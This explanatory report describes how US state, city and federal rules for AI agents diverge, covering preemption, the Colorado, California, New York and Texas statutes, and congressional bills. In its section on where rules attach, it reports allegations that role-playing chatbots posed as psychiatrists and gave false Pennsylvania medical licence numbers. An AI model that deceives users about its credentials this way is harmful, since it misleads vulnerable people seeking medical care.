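# State and city rules for AI agents: how they diverge, who moves in response, and what that does to safety

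## Which governments can make rules for AI agents?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions with little step-by-step human direction, in software or in a machine such as a driverless car. In the United States, Congress and federal agencies make some of the rules for AI agents, states make many more, and cities add their own where state law allows, so the rules differ from place to place. Driverless taxis carry passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco, while in Washington, D.C., several companies are testing such cars but cannot open a service until the law permits it, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report to the city's transportation department.

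People disagree about whether differences among state and city rules are good for safety. A state that tries an unusual rule may learn something the other forty-nine can use. It may also lose business to a laxer neighbour and loosen the rule to win it back. Which of these happens depends a good deal on which government has legal power over which part of the system, and on whether a company can escape a rule by moving.

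### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects these and other definitions and proposes treating "agent" as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency of memory and intent over time. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* has a simpler definition, covering systems that perceive and act on physical or virtual surroundings with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, included only those that handled most tasks by themselves, though they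 could still depend on a person for critical decisions.

A driverless taxi meets all of these definitions. Most commercial services run at Level 4, which means the car drives with no human input, but only in certain areas, weather and road types. A chatbot that gives health advice is a borderline case under every definition if it only answers questions. If it also books the appointment, orders the refill and checks back a week later, it clearly meets them, and a software update can add those functions to an existing product.

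Legislators have to decide which systems count as agents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026) is a staff analysis of a bill to define "agentic artificial intelligence" in state law, which the state Senate had passed 39 to 0. The bill would exclude a system that responds only to direct prompts and cannot reach out over a network or run commands on a computer, so it would not cover the question-and-answer health chatbot. Committee staff called the definition "neither simple nor broad" and offered a looser one. They reasoned that a company needs to be able to tell whether it is covered, because its duties can depend on the answer, and that other laws may reuse the definition. California's definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 code sections eighteen months later. If another state defines agents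 differently, the same chatbot could count as an agent there but not in California. It would still be regulated in both states, because many of the rules that apply to it concern medicine and never mention agents.

### Building a model and using one

Some rules govern how an AI system is made, and others govern how it is used in a particular place. State bills often call the companies and people who use these systems "deployers". *AI Policy Defined*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gives as examples a bank that screens loan applicants and a landlord who scores tenants. Colorado's original AI act, which legislators have since rewritten, covered any person "doing business in this state" who used a high-risk system.

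Tennessee has targeted how AI is trained. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), SB 1493 makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. People can also sue for $150,000, and courts can order a company to shut down or retrain the model. Engine lobbies for startups and dislikes the law, so this may be the harshest reading of it.

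The distinction matters because a developer usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere. A rule on use can stay local because, for example, a city can keep driverless taxis off its busiest street without changing the car. A rule on how the product is built is harder to keep local, because the developer must change the product for everyone, keep a separate version for one state, or not offer it in that state.

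### Who decides what

Federal and state governments have long divided responsibility for regulating cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, described the division in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, its early guidance for state legislatures. NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles and manages recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law, regulate insurance and liability, and run inspections if they want them. Buckley and colleagues add that cities manage curbs, infrastructure and operating permits.

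Authority over health advice is divided differently. States license doctors under their police power, the general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government lacks that power, so Congress acts in this area mainly through its power over commerce between states.

| | Driverless taxi | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Vehicle safety standards, recalls, interstate commerce | Interstate commerce; medical devices, where the software counts as one |
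| State | Registration, traffic law, insurance, liability, often a permit to test or deploy | Medical licensing, consumer protection, liability |
| City | Curbs, street works and operating permits, if the state agrees; its own vehicles | Little beyond what its own clinics and offices buy |

Driverless cars don't fit neatly into this arrangement, because their software is both equipment, which the federal government regulates, and the driver, which states regulate. Buckley and colleagues warn that this overlap could leave gaps in oversight. One response is the Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a 2019 model statute that its drafters offered to every state. Under it, a company declares itself the "automated driving provider" for a set of cars, becomes their legal driver, and is responsible for their traffic violations. NHTSA had asked states to leave the safety design and performance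 of the technology to the federal government alone, but the request wasn't binding, and many states went on to write their own rules for testing and deployment.

Cities are in the weakest position, since they have only the powers their states leave them. A number of states forbid their cities to regulate driverless cars directly. Tennessee and Utah both had such bans by about June 2023, according to a comparison that Buckley's team reproduces. But a city can nearly always control its own purchasing. It can refuse to buy a health chatbot for its clinics, or set conditions on the purchase, without regulating anyone.

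Some states had meanwhile begun to use their power over health care to regulate AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is when a higher government's law overrides a lower one's. State law can preempt city law, and federal law can preempt state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two ways federal preemption happens. A statute can explicitly override state law, or courts can infer that it does because federal regulation fills a whole field (such as nuclear safety), because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace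 traditional state powers unless that purpose was "clear and manifest", but it has not applied this presumption consistently.

Preemption can leave lower governments a lot of room to make their own rules, or none. Some preemptive laws set a floor, a minimum that states and cities may exceed. According to ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that advises on public-health law, the Clean Water Act does this by overriding state and local pollution standards weaker than the federal one and letting stricter ones stand.

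A ceiling forbids the lower government to go further, and car design has one. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, once a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state or city may have its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. The ceiling applies only where a federal standard exists, and the federal framework for automated driving is still incomplete. A state or city may also demand higher performance from vehicles it buys for its own use. Meeting the federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue, but federal law can still block some of those suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car-safety scheme displaced state injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover.

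According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of broad preemption want uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents want room for experiment. States could still try different rules and compare results under a federal floor, but not under a ceiling. Several bills on AI in general are before Congress. Until one passes, state laws will keep coming, because only preemption that Congress enacts can fully stop them, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). A presidential order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the department still has to win in court (Harvard Law Review, *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, 2026).

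### Where a rule attaches

A company's chance of escaping a rule by moving depends on what connects the rule to the state.

A state's connection to an AI agent may be that its developer is located there. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, the company's home state, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). If OpenAI had moved its headquarters to Texas some years earlier, he would have needed another basis for suing in California. Similarly, a state ban on training certain models binds developers most securely when they are in the state, but they can move away.

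A government's connection to an agent may also be that the agent acts in its territory. A driverless taxi in Washington, D.C., must follow the city's rules wherever its maker has its offices. The company can avoid those rules only by keeping its cars out of the city and giving up the fares.

The user's location can also be enough to let a state regulate an AI agent. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI. The company is incorporated in Delaware and has its main office in Redwood City, California. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character named Emilie, with whom users had interacted about 45,500 times. He told the character that he felt sad, empty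 and tired. The character brought up depression, offered to book an assessment, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. The state asked the court for an order under its Medical Practice Act, which does not require proof that anyone was hurt. These are allegations, and to win, the state must persuade the court that a company practises medicine when its software poses as a doctor. But the state's theory would still apply if the company moved to Nevada. To avoid it, the company would have to turn away users in Pennsylvania or change what its characters claim.

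States can rely on this last connection only so far. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts read the Constitution as barring states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a precedent that helps the states, the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs from farms in other states. *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours federal rules, argues that AI is different because it involves interstate commerce and speech far more than older goods did. Courts have not settled how much that difference matters.

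The taxi is in the same place as its user, but a software agent may not be. A Vermonter's agent might book a hotel in Nevada through a server in Virginia for a company in California, and each of the four states could find some reason to regulate the booking.

### Three kinds of sorting

Different rules can lead firms, people or activities to sort themselves among places, and each leaves its own traces in the evidence.

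Firms may leave a state or city whose rules apply to developers located there, and may stay out of one whose rules apply to agents that act there.

People may move to places whose mix of services, taxes and rules they prefer, which economists call Tiebout sorting, after Charles Tiebout. In principle, someone who cannot drive might prefer a city with driverless taxis.

Activity may move even when no firm or person relocates. A firm can arrange its business to fall under more lenient rules (regulatory arbitrage), and a user can open another website. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter tried the investigator's method on other companion and role-playing chatbots the month after Pennsylvania sued Character.AI. Characters on five more sites gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. This does not show that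 anyone switched from Character.AI to one of those sites, only that switching would have been quick.

### What would count as learning

Safety learning means finding out which rules and practices reduce harm, then applying that knowledge elsewhere. Differences between governments' rules help only if both happen. Suppose one state requires a safety review before driverless taxis open to the public and its neighbour does not. The contrast is informative if enough cars run in both states and both count crashes in ways an outsider can compare. Another government then has to act on the result, by adopting the review or by dropping a similar one if it made no difference. Copying a rule is not enough, because a ban on therapy chatbots could spread to thirty states without anyone measuring whether patients were better off.

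Divergence makes it harder to learn what improves safety when a government weakens a rule because a firm threatened to leave, without evidence that the rule was useless. The same happens when activity moves to places that collect no incident reports, because harm there goes uncounted. If a strict state's rule drives out every taxi operator, the state never finds out whether taxis under that rule would have been safer. When complaints about health chatbots fall after a ban, the ban may have worked, or residents may have moved to a site that no regulator in the state monitors.

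## How far do state and city rules on AI already differ?

State legislatures introduce far more AI bills than they pass, and only a minority of the laws they pass impose requirements on private companies. Engine counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026) counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July. The New York University center that Brennen directs had counted 121 in 39 states by the same point in 2025, and 159 in 46 states by the end of that year. Since July 2026, California has enacted several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or likeness), according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones 2026), a summary from a technology trade association.

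### What the counts measure

Most state AI bills do not become law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 introduced and 144 enacted in 2025. Rankings of states by number of bills are unreliable because they depend heavily on when legislators file. In January 2026, LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* listed 26 bills in Missouri, 14 in Florida and only six in New York. Yet New York had more than 130 AI measures pending in 2025, against almost 50 in California, according to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that New York, Illinois, Texas, California and Maryland had the most bills that year.

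Counts of state AI laws vary widely depending on what each tracker includes. The Consumer Federation cited a database with 219 AI laws for 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only that year's bills likely to affect private companies that build or use AI. It found 210 such bills in 42 states, of which 20 had passed.

Much of that gap consists of laws that place no duty on companies. Of the 136 laws reviewed in MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), 26 placed a duty on companies. The other 110 mostly dealt with government agencies' own use of AI, people who make deepfakes, or matters such as school budgets. Sixteen of the 26 applied to companies that use AI, and nearly all of those were narrow, including five on health care, three on chatbots, two on pricing algorithms and one on food delivery. Government's own use of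 AI was also the most common theme among bills in 2025, with 223 introduced, according to the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*.

Legislatures also copy one another, so a tracker's count of laws overstates how much the rules differ. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, six of them in states under full Democratic control and eight in states under full Republican control. Brennen found that most of the new laws build on the ones California and New York passed in 2025, with warnings that the chatbot is not human and safeguards around self-harm and sexual content.

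Counts of AI laws can also miss real differences. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under a medical licensing law that no AI tracker would list, and state laws on discrimination, negligence and fraud apply to AI agents too.

### Four statutes

Colorado, California, New York and Texas passed the AI laws that other legislatures discuss most often. California's and New York's regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. Colorado's covers decisions that affect individuals, and Texas's mostly forbids a short list of harmful purposes.

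| | Colorado SB 189 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Texas TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and business users of software that influences important decisions about people | Developers of the largest AI models | Developers of the largest AI models | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas, and government agencies |
| Penalties | Up to $20,000 per violation under consumer-protection law | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats | From $10,000 if the violator could fix the problem and $80,000 if not, plus daily fines |
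| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

Colorado passed the country's first broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, those that help decide matters such as jobs, housing and credit, to take reasonable care against discrimination. Industry groups called the duties vague and onerous. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law weeks before the new date, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Senators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, the House passed it 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

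Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output. Its duties apply when that output "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The developer must tell its business customers what the software is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it fails. The customer must notify the people affected and explain decisions that go against them. According to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026), the new law drops the earlier requirements to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact, and relies on existing anti-discrimination law to deal with bias.

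Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, though not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work and assumed it would take 40% of one full-time employee's time, so companies may see little risk of getting caught. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

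California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, disclose their safety assessments and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the threshold for a catastrophe as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage. Harm to one patient from a chatbot's dangerous advice is far below that threshold.

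The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and crossed the same threshold of operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how she offered a replacement copied almost word for word from California's law, and legislators bargained a few stronger terms back in.

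The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains the stronger terms. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. A large developer must also file a statement naming its owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, so the filing works much like a registration. The amended act does not require an independent audit. Its transparency section requires only that a large developer describe its use of outside assessors and the extent of their involvement, although Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), an overview from a centrist policy group, lists a yearly audit among New York's duties.

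The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on the same day as California's law. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or produce child sexual abuse material. Agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI and may not use it for social scoring. A violation generally depends on intent, so a company that causes harm through carelessness has usually not broken this law, though it may have broken others. The state also runs a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months under supervision while exempt from some rules.

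### Rules for agents

None of the four statutes is specifically about agents, although New York's and California's definitions of catastrophic risk include some things that only an agent could do. New York's, for example, covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft or assault if a person did it. The same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion apply, so an agent that empties one customer's bank account would not meet either definition. The customer would need to sue under ordinary law.

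States have begun to bar companies from arguing in such suits that the agent acted on its own. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Utah's 2024 AI law does something similar for consumer-protection claims. Under Colorado's SB 189, using automated technology does not excuse anyone from liability.

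Colorado has also gone furthest in dividing responsibility between the companies that develop AI tools and the businesses that use them. In a discrimination suit over a covered decision, courts must allocate fault between the two according to what each did. If the customer used the product in a way the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to, the developer is not liable under that section. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for discrimination the other committed. Without that rule, a large vendor could use its contract to shift its share of the cost onto a small customer. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that tracks these laws, warns businesses that most state AI laws hold them responsible for tools they buy from vendors.

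A few states have addressed whether an AI agent could itself be legally responsible. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for AI. *US States Move Forward With AI Laws* reports that an Ohio bill would do the same and would also keep AI systems from acting as spouses, managers or property owners. No state now treats an AI system as a legal person, so these bars mainly prevent a future argument that the agent, which has no money, owes the damages.

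Disclosure rules vary more because each state applies them to a different situation. Maine requires a business to tell customers that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. Texas requires disclosure from government agencies, and California requires it from operators of companion chatbots. Colorado's 2024 act would have required disclosure for consumer-facing AI generally, but SB 189 replaced that with notice about important decisions. SB 189 therefore doesn't require a shopping assistant to tell a customer in Denver that it is software if it makes no important decision about them.

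States have most often required a human decision in medicine. Minnesota and Utah forbid health insurers to deny care using AI unless a doctor reviews the case. States including Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington passed at least six more laws restricting insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026. Colorado instead exempted most health-care organizations from SB 189, except for decisions about hiring and financial assistance. The exemption covers only providers that operate from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company in Kansas that treats patients in Denver could have duties that a Denver clinic lacks. The company might argue that this discriminates against interstate commerce.

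### One hiring agent in four states

Suppose a retailer has shops in Denver, Los Angeles, Buffalo and Houston. It buys an agent that reads job applications, interviews candidates by chat, scores them and rejects the bottom half without human review.

From January 2027 the Denver shop must tell applicants in advance that it uses the agent, and a prominent notice on the application page is enough. If the agent rejects someone on 4 January, the retailer has until 3 February to send a plain-language description of the decision and the agent's part in it. It must also tell the applicant how to learn the agent's name, version and developer and the sources of the data it used. The applicant can correct factual errors and ask for a human to reconsider. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the agent and must look at the underlying evidence. But the retailer owes this review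 only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and with 20,000 rejected applicants it would surely argue that reviewing all of them is not commercially reasonable. The retailer must also keep records for three years. These rules cover an applicant who lives in Wyoming, because the job is in Colorado.

In Los Angeles, SB 53 requires nothing of the retailer, since it did not build the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a 2025 bill that would have imposed notice and fairness requirements on employers using AI, according to Center Forward. The retailer's duties come from two sets of state regulations. The civil-rights rules apply employment-discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the data for four years. The privacy rules require larger companies, from January 2027, to give notice before using automated technology for hiring and to explain its use on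 request. They also let people opt out, with exceptions for hiring. But the privacy rules exclude systems whose output gets meaningful human review, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. They do not apply if the Los Angeles manager reads each application and makes the decision.

A manager who did the same in Denver could not count on that result, because Colorado has no blanket exemption for human review. ZwillGen suggests an employer might argue that the score does not "materially influence" the outcome if the reviewer sees everything the agent saw and judges independently. The attorney general may write rules defining the phrase.

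In Buffalo, neither the RAISE Act nor any state law on automated hiring requires the retailer to notify applicants. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York AI Act would have required outside audits of high-risk systems, but it died in the Senate after passing the Assembly in 2025, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in '26* (2025). The ordinary ban on employment discrimination still applies, and New York City's law on hiring tools would also apply if the retailer opened a shop there.

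In Houston, the retailer may not deploy the agent with the intent to discriminate. It does not have to notify applicants, explain rejections or offer a human review. If the agent rejects women twice as often as men, that alone does not prove a violation of TRAIGA, because the act requires more than unequal results to show intent. An applicant could still sue under federal or state employment law, but might never learn that software made the decision.

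### What cities add

Cities have few rules on AI other than driverless cars, and most of them deal with the cities' own offices, streets or land. In 2019 San Francisco barred its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public, so a shop camera that is legal outside the city can be illegal inside it. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and partly reversed the ban two years later. Researchers could use these rules to test whether bans deprive police of useful evidence or prevent wrongful arrests, but only if cities kept comparable records before and after.

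Sidewalk delivery robots are closer to driverless taxis, since they move among people who never chose to deal with them. In 2017 San Francisco limited companies to testing three robots each, and nine in total, on industrial streets with little foot traffic. Virginia legalized the robots statewide that year but let localities prohibit them. More recently, according to Brennen, dozens of cities have used their long-standing control over land to pause data center construction.

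San José helped found the GovAI Coalition to set conditions on what it buys. The coalition is a group of public agencies that shares standard contract terms and a fact sheet on which vendors describe how their AI works and how well it performs. A vendor that refuses to fill in the fact sheet can still sell to other buyers in the city.

Texas cities have little room to write their own AI rules because TRAIGA supersedes any local ordinance, resolution or rule on the use of AI systems. An Austin ordinance modelled on Portland's would very probably be void. It is less clear whether TRAIGA overrides a city's conditions on its own purchases. A council resolution on what software city staff may use is literally a local rule on the use of AI, but the city is also acting as an ordinary customer. California's SB 53 blocks only newer local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Colorado's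 SB 189 has no clause on local ordinances.

### Substance, wording and timing

Part of the divergence in late 2026 comes from effective dates. Of the four statutes, only California's and Texas's are in force. Colorado's and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless the courts intervene. Until then, Colorado's AI law gives job applicants no more rights than Texas's does. Colorado's dates have been unreliable, as the legislature postponed one law and then replaced it.

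Much of the difference among the frontier laws is in their wording. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in laws and bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer that already publishes a framework for California can use most of it in New York. Jones's trade association objects that varying definitions and enforcement standards raise compliance costs, which can be true even where the duties are nearly the same. Such differences cost companies money without testing a different way to make AI safer.

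Small changes of wording can also change who has duties. Colorado's 2024 act covered AI output that could alter a decision, whereas SB 189 covers only output that actually affects the outcome. ZwillGen calls the new standard somewhat narrower. An employer whose manager receives an AI ranking but ignores it might have had duties under the 2024 act and have none under SB 189.

Fewer of the differences are substantive. Illinois requires large frontier developers to have outside auditors check them every year, while California and New York let developers assess themselves and disclose what they did. Republican-sponsored chatbot bills are more likely to include strong age verification and parental controls, so children in different states may get quite different versions of the same product. In hiring, Colorado gives rejected applicants an explanation and a chance at human review. California does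 so only in part, and its privacy duties don't apply if there is genuine human review. Texas relies on older discrimination law.

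## Will Congress or the states end the differences?

Congress is unlikely to end the differences among state AI rules before 2029, and the states will not end them on their own. The most likely exception is rules on how companies build the largest models, because the states that have such rules wrote similar ones. Proposals in Congress range from a near-total ban on state AI rules to a national minimum that states could exceed. The two chambers had dozens of AI bills before them by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

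### The attempt to switch off state law

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. The moratorium spared general laws that treated AI like any other technology, but it did not replace the suspended rules with federal ones. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and he could see that it would lose.

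Its supporters tried again that November. House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the idea, according to *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

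Trump then issued the December 2025 executive order, which told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money from them. The department can win only where the Constitution or an existing federal statute forbids the state law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after the order, once legislators had agreed to soften the act, and California's and Texas's main AI laws took effect within weeks of the order. Colorado did retreat, but its legislators had postponed their law before Trump acted.

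The threat to funding may have led some state legislators to hold back on AI laws to protect federal grants. Ten fewer states passed AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, though some of the drop is because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular legislative session in even years. In March 2026 Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to repeal the order, according to Murphy's office (*Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

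The White House had published a legislative framework on 20 March that asked Congress to preempt state laws, which Trump could not order himself. Republicans did not all want the same kind of preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee proposed a bill with a federal floor, which would displace state laws only where they conflicted with it and allow stronger ones, according to *Federal AI Activity and the Growing Tension Over State Preemption*, a comparison of the two plans by the law firm Reed Smith.

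### Narrower ceilings

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but not how people use them. The freeze would have covered local laws too, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal duties. Large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents, and hire federally licensed outside organizations to assess them.

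*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, sorts state laws into three groups by how the draft would treat them. The draft would turn California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into national standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. It would override laws that specifically regulate model development, including California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of the state's requirement on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. It would leave alone state rules on deploying or using AI, general laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy, and common-law suits over defective products.

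Under that scheme, Colorado's notices to rejected job applicants and state bans on therapy chatbots would survive. Tennessee's law making it a felony to train AI to provide emotional support would very probably be preempted. California's training-data law is harder to classify. It applies when a developer offers its system to Californians, which looks like distribution, but Trahan's office counts it as a rule about development. A state's rule on use could also affect development. If a state forbade companion chatbots to encourage self-harm, for example, a company might have to retrain its model to comply. Courts would have spent much of the three years deciding which laws regulated development.

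Opposition came quickly and from both parties. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Some of them feared for Massachusetts's data-privacy protections, although Trahan's office had said the draft would preserve general privacy laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections from industry, civil-society and labor groups. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

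Another objection was timing, because the draft would have relied on evaluation methods, metrics and licensed assessors that do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that if preemption took effect first, the result could be "a gap in which operative state law is gone". The draft proposed $100 million a year for the federal centre that would run the system, which now gets $15 million. A bigger budget would speed up the work, but the states' own laws would be preempted while they waited.

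According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors reworked the safety provisions over seven weeks and narrowed the preemption of state law. They introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. The bill would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. States could not set stricter rules in the areas it covers, so New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would probably give way to whatever deadline Congress chose. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gave whistleblowers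 no way to report violations.

Meanwhile three senators, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would have let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, but the senators published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cites sources who said no other bill had a chance before 2027. Within three weeks the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

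| Proposal | Floor or ceiling | State rules that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ceiling, with no federal rules beneath it | General laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Blackburn bill, March 2026 | Floor | Those that do not conflict with it, including stronger ones |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Ceiling on model development, for three years | Rules on deployment and use; general laws; common-law suits |
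| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling on transparency, audits and reporting for catastrophic risk | Rules on other subjects, such as hiring or medicine |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Ceiling of unsettled reach | Unsettled |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Floor | Stronger ones |

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading AI companies. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three have yet to publish the bill's text. The bill would require much the same of developers as the FRONTIER Act, so the two groups of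 sponsors disagree mainly over whether states may require more.

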